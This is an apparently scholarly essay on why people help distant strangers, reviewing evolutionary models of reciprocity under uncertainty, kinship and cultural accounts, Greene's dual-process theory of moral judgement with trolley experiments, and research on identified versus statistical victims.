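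They add that selection needs only encounters whose future is too short to make cooperation worthwhile, even if the two people might meet again. Suppose two people each gain 5 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while one who refuses a cooperative partner gains 7. If a single refusal ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worthwhile only when the chance of another meeting is above 40%. If hunger raises the 7 to 17, the chance must be above 80%. Our ancestors must have met people on both sides of such thresholds, and selection should have favoured those who could tell the difference. Someone who refuses to cooperate when the chance of another meeting is 30% has no reason to cooperate when it is zero.

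People today can tell repeated encounters from one-off ones. In experiments where players contributed to a common pool and could punish those who gave little, they contributed 95% of their money when they stayed in the same group and 60 to 70% when they met new partners each time. Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 participants in anonymous experiments whether they had believed that their partners were new and would not learn who they were, and 96% said yes.

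This is good evidence against a crude version of the misfiring claim, in which people treat every stranger as a cousin. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the old cues still have some effect on people who know better. Contributions fell when partners would not meet again, but they remained well above zero, and the remainder still needs explaining. Fehr and Henrich discuss an experiment that illustrates how a cue can affect people who know better, though they draw the opposite lesson from it. Most people refused to eat fudge in the shape of faeces, even after watching someone make it. Fehr and Henrich bet that about $20 would change their minds, but that no sum would get them to eat real faeces. If so, disgust doesn't overpower judgement, but the shape still put people off when they knew it was only fudge.

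The forager evidence is also mainly about adults who came to trade, marry or raid. Selection could have made people wary of an armed man at the edge of camp without making them wary of a crying child, and the child is closer to what the BBC showed from Korem. The experiments also didn't test responses to suffering, because the partners were faceless and nobody was in distress.

### Generosity as the cheaper error

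In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues answered the argument about strangers by dropping the assumption that people know whether they will meet again. Someone who helps a person she never sees again loses only what she gave that one time, but someone who refuses to help a future partner may lose years of exchange. If the loss from refusing is much larger, selection should favour people who often help strangers they will never meet again.

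They tested this with simulated agents. Each generation had 500 agents, sorted at random into pairs that would interact either once or many times. Before the first round, each agent received a number as a clue to which kind of pair it was in. The numbers were drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of pair, and tended to be higher for pairs that would interact many times. The agent could then either play tit-for-tat or refuse to cooperate in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

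In one set of simulations, agents made the best possible use of the clue to judge whether an encounter was more likely to be single or lasting. How often they cooperated after judging it probably single could evolve, starting from near zero. In one version, help gave the recipient three times what the helper lost, half the pairs met only once, and the clue's average differed by two standard deviations between single and lasting encounters. Agents who judged an encounter probably single were wrong 16% of the time. They nonetheless evolved to cooperate after 87% of these judgments when lasting pairs averaged five rounds, and after 96% when they averaged ten. With a better clue and an error rate of only 7%, they still cooperated 47% of the time when lasting pairs averaged ten rounds.

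Cooperating can earn more on average than refusing, even when a lasting relationship is unlikely. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, and the partner is willing to cooperate. Cooperating earns 2 points in a single encounter and 20 over ten rounds, while refusing earns 3 once. With a 16% chance of a lasting relationship, cooperating earns an average of 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 20, or about 4.9 points. With a 7% chance, it earns about 3.3. Refusing earns more on average only when the chance falls below one in eighteen.

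In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing a relationship would last could evolve. They became very hard to convince that an encounter was a one-time event. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-time encounters and refused to cooperate in only 1% of repeated ones.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, treats this model as the best formal case for mismatch, but the simulated world never changes, so the agents are adapted to the world they live in. Their generosity towards passing strangers is like a deer's sprint from a false alarm, a mistake that even a well-adapted animal sometimes makes. The model describes mismatch only if we also assume that modern life contains far more one-off encounters than the past did, or makes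 them harder to recognise.

How much the model explains depends on how finely people judge their chances of seeing someone again. At a real pond the rescuer may well meet the child's family again, so generosity is a reasonable bet. For a viewer in Leeds, the chance of dealing with a given farmer at Korem might be one in a million, and with the payoffs above the two would have to expect half a million exchanges for her to gain by helping. If she weighed those odds, she would keep her money. She would give only if her mind treated all "probably single" encounters alike, as in the first set of simulations, or took a face on a screen as a sign that somebody was nearby. The second possibility is the misfiring claim again, in which television broke the link between seeing a face and being near the person.

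Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, show that when a model specifies agents' psychology well enough for selection to act on it, the agents evolve to behave exactly as an unbiased, rational agent would. This result does not support the idea of a special bias towards generosity. They also found that cooperation in single encounters does not reliably evolve if agents can change their behaviour when they learn more about how long a relationship will last, as real people can.

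### Apology, forgiveness and the first move

Zefferman objects that Delton and colleagues gave their agents only two strategies. An agent that refused in the first round had to keep refusing forever, so it always lost the whole relationship, whereas people can apologise after a bad start. Zefferman reran the model with all 750 original combinations of settings but gave the agents other strategies.

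One new strategy, which he named DIMAS after the repentant thief of the Bible, refuses in the first round and cooperates from then on. Against tit-for-tat, it gains the cost of one act of help in round one. In round two tit-for-tat retaliates, so it loses one act of help from the partner, and after that the two get along. The price of refusing has fallen from a whole relationship to a single favour. If the agents have no clue at all about how long an encounter will last, opening with cooperation can hold its own only if

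c < b × w × (1 − P)

where P is the share of encounters that are single and w is the chance that a lasting one continues for another round. With help worth three times its cost, half the encounters single and w at 0.9, an early refusal saves 1 and loses 1.35 on average. Cooperation survives, but by a small margin.

The margin disappears when some partners forgive a first refusal. Zefferman replaced the agents' uncooperative strategy with one that refuses once, then cooperates for as long as its partner does. He also started 5% of the population with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two refusals in a row. When these two strategies meet, the first refusal goes unpunished. First-round cooperation almost vanished, and agents came to refuse at first even when the clue strongly suggested a lasting relationship.

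For the case with no clue, he also counted how many of 250 combinations of settings would lead a population to spend most of its time cooperating from the first round. The count was 163 with the original strategies, 106 with DIMAS, and zero with the forgiving strategy and the cautious one.

In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (2014), Delton and Krasnow reply that these results agree with their model. If refusing first is the best move even between people certain to meet again, then mistaking a lasting relationship for a single encounter does no harm, and nothing is gained by avoiding it. They had assumed that reciprocity existed and asked what uncertainty would add to it. They point out that Fehr and Henrich make the same assumption.

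The reply's logic is right, but it leaves a narrower result than the 2011 paper seemed to offer. Generosity extends to strangers only where people who will meet again do best by helping at the first meeting. Whether our ancestors lived in such conditions depends on how readily they forgave someone who didn't help at first, and no simulation can settle that. Zefferman thinks this readiness varied between societies, and that people did better by learning the local custom than by inheriting a fixed habit of kindness.

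### Norms, and the reach of kinship

On the cultural account, people treat strangers well where norms and institutions have taught them to. Repeated dealings can settle into many stable patterns, and a group tends to stay in the one it reaches. Zefferman describes a case in which a population is equally likely to end up helping or refusing to help at first meetings. The helpers earn more, so their custom can spread at the expense of the other if groups compete. Price (2008), reviewing two books by supporters of such theories, connects the theories with renewed interest in selection between groups, an idea many biologists distrust.

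*Super-additive cooperation*, a theoretical study, concludes that neither repeated interaction nor group competition alone reliably supports cooperation in single encounters when people can choose how much to give. The usual models only let people help or refuse, which makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is.

The cultural account also predicts that people in different societies will treat strangers differently, and they do. When Henrich and his colleagues ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies, a society's involvement in markets and the local rewards for cooperation predicted generosity much better than the players' individual characteristics did.

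Two large studies from 2019 trace some of this variation to family structure. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Benjamin Enke measured how tightly extended families bound people together in the past, using anthropologists' records of more than a thousand ethnic groups. A group scored higher if people lived in extended households, settled with parents after marriage, traced descent through one side of the family, and belonged to local clans. Where ancestral kinship was tighter, people today trust those they know much more than strangers, and their moral values put more weight on loyalty to the community and less on rules that apply to everyone. Enke made comparisons between countries, between ethnic groups within a country, and among migrants.

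In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad and colleagues used a similar index that also counted cousin marriage and polygamy. They argued that, from about the sixth century, the Church that later became Roman Catholic weakened Europe's clans by banning marriage between relatives, eventually including distant cousins. They compared 24 psychological measures with the strength of kinship institutions and with the number of centuries a population had spent under that Church. Longer exposure was associated with weaker kinship, more individualism, and more trust and fairness towards strangers. The pattern also appeared among regions within Europe and among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country.

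The comparisons among migrants are the strongest evidence, because people living under the same courts and police still differed according to where their families came from. They are not decisive, since people who emigrate are not a random sample of those who could have emigrated.

Comparisons between countries face a more general criticism. Neighbouring countries tend to be similar in religion, climate, wealth and other ways, so fifty countries provide far fewer than fifty independent observations. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies that explain modern differences by events in the distant past. In most of them, random numbers that varied smoothly across the map often fit the data better than the historical variable did. Scott Claessens, Thanos Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson (2023) found that many published correlations between national characteristics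 weaken once the analysis accounts for how close countries are and how closely related their languages are. These criticisms apply more strongly to the proposed effect of the medieval Church than to the differences among migrants. It is also uncertain what caused what, because growing towns and markets could have both loosened family ties and made it worthwhile to trust strangers.

Trusting a stranger at a market stall is different from feeding one in Ethiopia. The Charities Aid Foundation found that Europeans give away a smaller share of their income than Africans do, although extended families matter more in Africa. We would expect the opposite if weak kinship ties made people generous to everyone. But the figures include money handed directly to people in need, many of whom the giver probably knows, so they don't refute the cultural account. A better test would count only gifts to people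 outside the giver's community, and would compare how people from different societies respond to the same face. We would expect similar responses to the face everywhere if the misfiring claim is right, and gifts that vary with the norms people grew up with if the cultural account is right.

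## Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement

If people respond to a starving person's face on television and ignore the same famine in print, their minds must treat the two kinds of information differently. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist at Harvard, has a theory of how they do so, though he developed it to explain when people think it right to kill one person to save five. According to his *dual-process theory*, moral judgement comes from automatic emotional responses and from slower controlled reasoning. Most of the evidence concerns harming people, so applying the theory to rescuing a child from a pond requires a good deal of further argument.

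### Automatic settings and manual mode

Greene told Harvard Magazine that the moral mind is like a camera. He likened emotional responses to the presets for portraits and landscapes, which are quick and efficient but can't adapt to an unusual scene. Reasoning, in his comparison, is like manual mode, which can handle any scene but takes time and effort.

Suppose you have to judge whether you may do something harmful for the sake of a good result. Some features of the act, such as laying hands on the victim, trigger a feeling that it is wrong, without any weighing of results. You can also compare what would happen if you acted with what would happen if you didn't. If you don't have the feeling, the comparison usually decides the matter. If you do have it and the comparison favours acting, the two conflict, and you either go with the feeling or make the effort to override it.

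Greene names the possible answers by their content. A *characteristically consequentialist* judgement is one that people would naturally justify by the greater good ("better to lose one life than five"). A *characteristically deontological* judgement is one that they would naturally justify by a right or a duty ("you can't use a person like that"). Neither label says how anyone reached the answer. Someone who approves a killing because he dislikes the victim has still made a characteristically consequentialist judgement if the killing would save more people. It is a further claim, and one that experiments can test, that deontological answers tend to come from automatic feelings and consequentialist ones from controlled reasoning. (The experimental papers mostly write "utilitarian" for consequentialist answers, after the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being,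 counting everyone equally.)

### The switch and the footbridge

In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene describes the two dilemmas that prompted the theory. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say this is wrong, although pushing him would also kill one person and save five.

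In 2001 Greene and four colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine people, who responded to sixty dilemmas in a brain scanner. They sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" ones, like the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, like the switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions that people use to hold information in mind. People were also slow to answer when they approved of a personal harm, as expected if they first had to overcome a feeling.

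Both results look weaker now. The brain regions thought to reflect emotion belong to a network that is active whenever people imagine things not in front of them. Greene now thinks that personal dilemmas engage this network because they make for "gripping mental television", which may be both a cause and an effect of the emotion. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that when McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma, the response-time effect came from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the harm, and vanished without them. Greene largely accepted the criticism, and turned from comparing types of dilemma to comparing types of answer.

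He had already begun to do that in 2004, in a larger scanning study of 41 people. In one dilemma, participants judged whether it was acceptable to smother their crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding, including the baby. When people approved of such harms, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in abstract reasoning and self-control. This supports the theory better than the 2001 result does, because it compares different answers to the same kind of dilemma. But approval was also associated with activity in a region that the researchers had linked to emotion. They concluded that consequentialist answers do not depend on reasoning alone.

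Scans like these cannot show what causes an answer. Quinlan and Cohen add that these brain regions are involved in many processes, so activity in one of them is poor evidence of a particular process. Experiments that interfere with only one of the two processes would be more convincing.

### Distraction, drugs and brain damage

In 2008, Greene and four colleagues tested whether consequentialist answers need controlled reasoning, in which case a second mental task should make them slower or less common. People read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition they also had to press a key whenever a 5 went by. The extra task slowed consequentialist answers and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones, but people gave consequentialist answers just as often with the task as without it.

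Later studies have had mixed results. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people remember a pattern of dots while they judged whether to kill one person to save five. Fewer people approved of the killing when the pattern was harder. When the killing would save 500, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference, perhaps because the right answer no longer took much thought. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, a much larger study, found no general effect of distraction or time pressure. People under time pressure gave consequentialist answers in 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for people told to wait, with more than 540 people in each group. This difference is small and in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

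The better evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead that people seem to need for their feelings to guide their decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six such patients. On footbridge-like dilemmas the patients approved of the harm much more often than other people did, and Greene reports that across studies such patients give up to five times as many consequentialist answers. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of patient studies, reports that they also decide faster and sweat less over these dilemmas, but that their answers to other moral questions are typically normal. They are also more willing than other people to put five strangers before a sister, so the emotional response they lack seems to support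 some loyalty to kin as well as the rule against pushing.

Drug studies provide similar evidence. Citalopram, an antidepressant that heightens emotional reactions in the short term, made people less willing to approve of such harms, while lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, made them more willing.

However, blunted emotion cannot fully explain the patients' answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much feeling rather than too little. Greene proposes that the damaged region weighs different signals against each other, so that without it an explicit count of lives overrides the alarm about pushing, and a simple rule about fairness overrides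 the prospect of money. This is plausible, though he arrived at it after seeing the results.

Patients with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble imagining scenes, are harder to explain. If mental images contribute to the emotional response against pushing, these patients should be more willing to push. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that they were less willing than healthy people, and more emotionally aroused. They evidently had the emotional response without much mental imagery.

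### Learned alarms

Why should pushing set off an alarm at all? In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed an answer based on two ways of learning, which researchers had worked out in studies of reward. In *model-free* learning, an action gets a value of its own from what has followed it in the past. After each experience, the value moves part of the way towards the latest result:

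new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, so its value is 0, that each push earns a scolding worth −10, and that α is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and −4.9 after three, and it goes on approaching −10. Once the value is low, pushing feels bad whatever it would achieve on a given occasion, because nothing in the formula refers to the present consequences.

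In *model-based* learning, people work out the value of an action by predicting its likely consequences from their understanding of how the world works. In the footbridge case, one person dies if you push and five die if you don't, so pushing has the higher value. But the stored value of pushing is still close to −10, so the two systems conflict.

Cushman and his colleagues had found some support for this in an experiment published in 2012. They asked people to perform pretend harms, such as hitting the experimenter's false leg with a hammer. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, yet they showed more bodily stress than when they watched somebody else do the same thing. The action itself seems to have felt bad to them, much as the shape of the fudge put people off eating it.

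This version changes what an evolutionary account has to explain. Selection may have given people the ability to learn, and a dislike of disapproval or of others' distress, while each person's experience supplied the particular alarms. A feeling that is quick and hard to shake off could therefore have been learned on the playground rather than inherited as an adaptation to life in small bands.

### From the footbridge to the envelope

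Greene extended the theory to helping in a 2003 paper, *From neural "is" to moral "ought"*. He used two cases from the philosopher Peter Unger that resemble the pond and the envelope. In the first, a driver finds an injured man by the roadside and can take him to hospital, but the blood will ruin the car's leather seats. In the second, someone gets a letter from an aid charity asking for $200. Most people think it monstrous to drive on and acceptable to ignore the letter. Greene suggested that the injured man sets off an emotional alarm and the letter does not, because our ancestors had no way to help people so far away. This explanation adds a psychological mechanism to the missing-cue claim. His book *Moral Tribes* (2013) applies the same idea to Singer's pond.

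People's judgements do differ in the way Greene says. In an experiment reported in *Moral Tribes*, his student Jay Musen asked people to imagine being on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon strikes. They could help by giving money, and 68% said that they had an obligation to do so. Others imagined being at home while a friend in that country showed them the devastation live on a smartphone. Only 34% of this group said that they had to give, although they would see much the same things. This makes it unlikely that distance matters only because distant suffering is less vivid.

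There is less evidence that the alarm causes the difference. The 2001 dilemmas included a version of the injured man among the personal ones and a version of the charity letter among the impersonal ones, but the researchers averaged the scans over each set, so we can't use the results to compare these two cases. I know of no study that measured people's emotional responses to the pond and the envelope and then checked whether they accounted for the difference in judgement. The claim that natural selection tied the alarm to nearness rests on the argument about ancestral conditions, and no trolley experiment tests it. Learning could also explain the pattern. Adults scold children for ignoring a crying playmate, but hardly ever scold anyone for throwing away a charity letter. If that is the reason, people who grew up in households that disapproved of throwing away charity appeals should feel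 a pang when they do it.

It is also unclear which emotional alarm Greene has in mind. In a later set of experiments, he and his colleagues varied how the man on the footbridge falls. Approval was 31% for pushing him by hand, 63% for dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch, and 59% when the switch was beside him on the bridge. Bodily force therefore mattered a good deal, and distance hardly at all. Walking past a drowning child involves no bodily force, and neither does throwing away a letter asking for help for a distant one. Whatever makes people wade into the pond must respond to something else, so the evidence about pushing is at best an analogy for it.

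Feeling and reasoning also line up differently in the two problems. They conflict on the footbridge, but at the pond both favour saving the child, and only the shoes and the lateness count against it. With the envelope, reasoning favours giving but little feeling supports it, so self-interest meets less resistance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Integrative Moral Cognition* reports a lecture in which Greene treated these as problems of the same kind, where intuitions that once served our ancestors now hinder the greater good. But someone with a weak emotional alarm should be readier than most people to push the man and slower than most to wade into the pond.

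### Fast answers, compromises and pushing around the world

If consequentialist answers come from slow correction of a quick feeling, people who give them should start with the deontological answer and then change their minds. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking people for two answers, one immediately and one after reflection. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of these pairs of answers were consequentialist both times, and only 11% changed from deontological to consequentialist. So when the final answer was consequentialist, the immediate answer was too in nearly nine in ten cases.

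Greene conceded much of this in a commentary, *Dual-Process Moral Judgment Beyond Fast and Slow*. He agreed that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, and said the theory needed revising. He still thinks two distinct processes are at work, mainly because of the evidence from patients with brain damage. That seems right to me for judgements about harm, since a single process can't easily explain why the damage affects one kind of answer so selectively. But without the difference in speed, the camera analogy and the popular picture of quick, primitive feelings controlled by slow reason lose much of their appeal.

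Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022) objected that trolley dilemmas allow only two answers, so they cannot show whether people would prefer a compromise. They described a war in which bombing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers, and let people choose how many civilians to sacrifice. Many chose an intermediate number. Their choices also changed consistently with the number of soldiers saved per civilian, as if they were weighing two values against each other. The researchers argued that a theory in which one process overrides the other could not predict this pattern.

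Greene replied in a published letter that his theory leaves room for compromises. His earlier chapter gives this some support. It describes a study in which the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, tracked how bad a harmful act felt, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was most active when people had to judge everything together. A theory with a weighing stage allows compromises, but it also allows almost any other answer unless someone can say beforehand how much weight each side will get.

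The effect of bodily force, at least, is widespread. In 2022 Bago and a large team repeated Greene's experiments on pushing with about 27,500 people in 45 countries. In every group of countries, people disapproved more of killing someone when it took muscular force. In Western countries force also mattered more when the death was a means of saving the others than when it was a side effect, but the evidence elsewhere was inconclusive. We would expect a universal dislike of pushing people to their deaths if the alarm were inherited, but also if parents everywhere told their children not to push.

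Quinlan and Cohen think the whole method is at fault. They say researchers can infer how someone reasoned from the answer only by assuming that people reason in just two ways, that each way always leads to one particular answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. An even split between the answers could just as well come from people choosing at random. They are right that a single answer reveals little about how someone reached it, and that researchers often write as if it revealed more. But the theory does not need such strong assumptions. If people sometimes err, differences between patients and healthy people, or between distracted and undistracted people, will usually shrink but not vanish. Their complaint that the theory is vague is harder to answer. It does not specify how the two processes compete or what triggers an emotional response, so its supporters can explain an awkward result afterwards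 by saying that no such response was triggered.

### Sacrificing one person and caring about strangers

The footbridge case is about whether to sacrifice somebody else, and the envelope case is about whether to give up something of your own for a stranger. Utilitarians say yes to both because they think everybody's well-being counts equally. If ordinary people's answers also had a single source, those who would push the man should be more inclined to send the money. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked for this link in four online studies of Americans and did not find it.

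In one study, 283 people imagined that they had received a $100 bonus and said how much they would give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who approved of more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1). In another study, 190 people judged whether it is wrong to leave a child to drown, then whether it is wrong not to give money for children in poor countries, and whether people in rich countries ought to help the poor abroad. Their views on distant need barely correlated with their views on the footbridge and similar cases (−0.03). With that many people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.1 but is unlikely to be much higher.

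Some people may care about strangers but doubt that aid works, so for a fourth study Kahane and colleagues wrote dilemmas that spelled out the greater benefit of helping. In one, John throws away an envelope from a charity and buys a new mobile phone. The 232 participants rated how wrong such choices were, and their ratings again did not correlate with their trolley answers (−0.04). Participants could also give away up to a dollar of real money. Those who condemned John gave no more than those who did not, so the study's own measure of impartial concern did not predict giving either. This is a weak test of charity, because the sums were tiny and 41% gave nothing, but most of these results concern opinions about giving, which may not match what people actually give.

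Among 194 people in the first study, those who approved of more sacrifices in trolley problems scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative attitudes (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient towards an executive who padded his expenses. These correlations are modest, and the one with callousness did not appear in the third study. Still, they suggest that some people approve of pushing the man because it does not bother them much. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* concludes more generally that a person can reach the consequentialist answer either by controlling a strong feeling or by having a weak one, which means that the answer alone does not show how they reached it.

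Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, named the two attitudes separately. *Instrumental harm* is willingness to harm some people when this is necessary to produce more good overall. *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's well-being, including that of distant strangers, even when it requires self-sacrifice. To measure these attitudes, the team collected 94 statements from the literature on utilitarianism, had eleven moral philosophers review them, and gave the remaining 77 to 960 people. Answers to statements about impartial beneficence, such as that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could do others a lot of good, tended to go together. Answers to statements about harming an innocent person to help several others also tended to go together, and the two groups of statements formed separate scales.

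People with more sympathy for others, and those who identified with humanity as a whole, scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Callous people scored higher on instrumental harm, and religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. The two attitudes were closely correlated only among moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers try to make their opinions consistent. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of newer methods, notes that answers to trolley dilemmas correlate with instrumental harm but not reliably with impartial beneficence.

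Greene and three co-authors, led by Paul Conway, replied in 2018 in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They said that they had always used "utilitarian" for the content of an answer, whatever the motive behind it. They also found that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists are especially likely to approve of the sacrifices. Their main argument was statistical. Someone who approves of pushing may care more about saving lives or less about doing harm, and a count of trolley answers mixes these up. To separate them, the researchers added dilemmas in which the harm would do little good, so that a concern for results and a dislike of harming both recommend refusing. Let U be the probability that concern for results decides the answer, and D the probability that dislike of harming decides it when concern for results does not. Then

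refusals when the harm does little good = U + (1 − U)D

refusals when the harm saves more lives = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Suppose Ann refuses 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones. Her U is 0.4, and her D is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Bob refuses 70% and 30%, so his U is also 0.4, but his D is only 0.5. Bob cares as much about results as Ann does but minds harming people less. Yet he counts as more utilitarian by the usual measure, because he approves of 70% of the useful sacrifices and she approves of 50%. Conway and his colleagues found that more callous people tended to have a lower D but not a higher U. People with a higher U tended to have more moral concern about preventing harm.

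This rescues part of Greene's position. Some people who approve of the sacrifice do so because they want fewer people to die, and the link with callousness comes from those who don't much mind doing harm. But it does not connect the trolley case to the envelope case. Kahane and colleagues had pointed out that caring more about five lives than one does not amount to impartiality when all six people are strangers on the same stretch of track. Nobody in the standard dilemma has to choose between a stranger and a relative, or give up anything. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites studies in which people's approval of a sacrifice depended on whether it involved compatriots or foreigners, and family members or strangers.

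Greene could fairly answer that his theory is about processes within a person, and that differences between people are a separate matter. He compares moral dilemmas to the flashing checkerboards that vision scientists use, which reveal how the eye works although nobody meets them in daily life. That is a good defence of trolley experiments for studying how people judge harm, but a poor reason to expect them to predict behaviour, and they may not do so even for harm. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and two colleagues told people that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Only 16% left the button alone, compared with 34% of those who just read about the choice, and earlier answers to questionnaires and hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press.

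The difficulty is greater for charity, because emotion may lead people to help distant strangers. Kahane and colleagues cite studies of people who gave a kidney to a stranger. On average, these donors had a larger right amygdala than other people and were better at recognising fear in a face, whereas people with psychopathic traits tend to have a smaller amygdala and to recognise fear less well. A few extreme altruists cannot represent everyone who answers an appeal, but if they are any guide, people who help distant strangers do not do it by overriding their emotions. They may simply respond emotionally to the distress of more people.

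Researchers could test Greene's extension fairly easily by presenting the pond and envelope cases to patients with ventromedial damage. If the alarm has the effect he proposes, these patients should see less difference than other people do between walking past the child and throwing away the letter.

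## Identified and statistical victims

If people ignore distant need because the usual cues are missing, a charity appeal that supplies some of those cues, such as a child's name and photograph, should raise more money than one that gives a statistic. Psychologists have tested this prediction for more than twenty years, and for most of that time they thought they had confirmed it.

The distinction between identified and statistical victims goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1968 how much governments should spend on saving lives. He supposed that many people would mail coins to help a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but that the public would hardly react to news that worse hospitals would cause a few more deaths. A particular person's death arouses guilt and awe, he wrote, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". The girl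 is an *identified victim*, a particular person already singled out as in need. The hospital patients are *statistical victims*, unspecified members of a group known only by number. The *identifiable victim effect* is people's tendency to give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims in the same need.

Small and Loewenstein (2003) give the standard example in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. In 1987 a toddler named Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and people sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein say the money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive care. But people remember the case because it was unusual. Nobody writes about the many appeals that give a sick child's name and photograph and raise almost nothing.

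### Four differences under one label

Jessica differed in at least four ways from the children whom preventive care would have saved. She was already in the well, whereas nobody could say which children would later fall ill. Viewers knew her name and her face. She was a single victim. Rescuing her would also solve the whole problem, because nobody else was at risk in that well. The child in the pond shares all of these features except a known name. In the original envelope case, nobody has picked out or described the child, who is one of a great many at risk.

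Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tried to separate four possible causes in 1997. The first two were vividness and the share of the group at risk that a rescue would save. The third was certainty, since an identified victim will surely die without help while a statistical death is only probable. The fourth was timing, because we consider an identified victim after the accident, when it is easier to feel responsible or to blame someone. Small and Loewenstein report that only the share of the group saved received strong support. A disease that kills all 100 people exposed to it seems much more alarming than one that kills 100 people across a whole country. An identified victim is the extreme case because that one person is the whole group at risk.

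On this account, identifying a victim has no special effect. A charity could get the same response by telling donors that their money would save everyone in one small village.

### Singling someone out without describing them

Small and Loewenstein doubted that this was the full explanation, but it is hard to identify someone without also describing them. Even a first name usually reveals the person's sex, and donors may respond to that. So the researchers varied only whether the recipient had already been picked.

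In the laboratory version, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens. Half of them lost their tokens in a draw, and those who kept theirs could share with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. They learned nothing about the person from the number, and nobody found out who had been matched with whom. Across 76 decisions, gifts averaged $3.42 when the giver drew first and $2.12 when the giver decided first. Similar shares of the two groups gave nothing (15% and 19%), but 46% of those who drew first gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of those who decided first.

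For the second experiment, researchers paid 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places $5 to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four needy families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and the share who gave anything fell from 69.5% to 56.9%.

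These experiments are clever because everybody read the same descriptions or none at all, but their statistical evidence is not strong. Both results only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.02 and p = 0.05). In the laboratory experiment, the researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one condition or the other. Students in the same session may have resembled each other for unrelated reasons, so the 76 decisions provide less evidence than 76 independent ones would.

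Researchers compare results like these using the *effect size d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual gifts vary. They usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. The laboratory result has a *d* of about 0.6, and the Pittsburgh result about 0.26.

### Rokia and the millions

The best-known experiments compared appeals that differed in several ways at once. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) showed people who had just earned a few dollars one of two appeals for hunger relief in Africa. One described Rokia, a girl in Mali who faced starvation, and included her photograph. The other gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of people. Those who read about Rokia donated more.

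The team then tested how deliberation affects giving. Participants who first read an explanation of the identifiable victim effect gave less to Rokia than other people did, and no more to the statistical victims. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced what she received. In another experiment, people first either did calculations or answered questions about their feelings. Those who had done calculations gave less to Rokia but about the same to the statistical victims. This seemed to fit Greene's dual-process theory well. Deliberation weakened the feeling for one child without creating any for the others, so a charity that reasoned with its donors would lose money.

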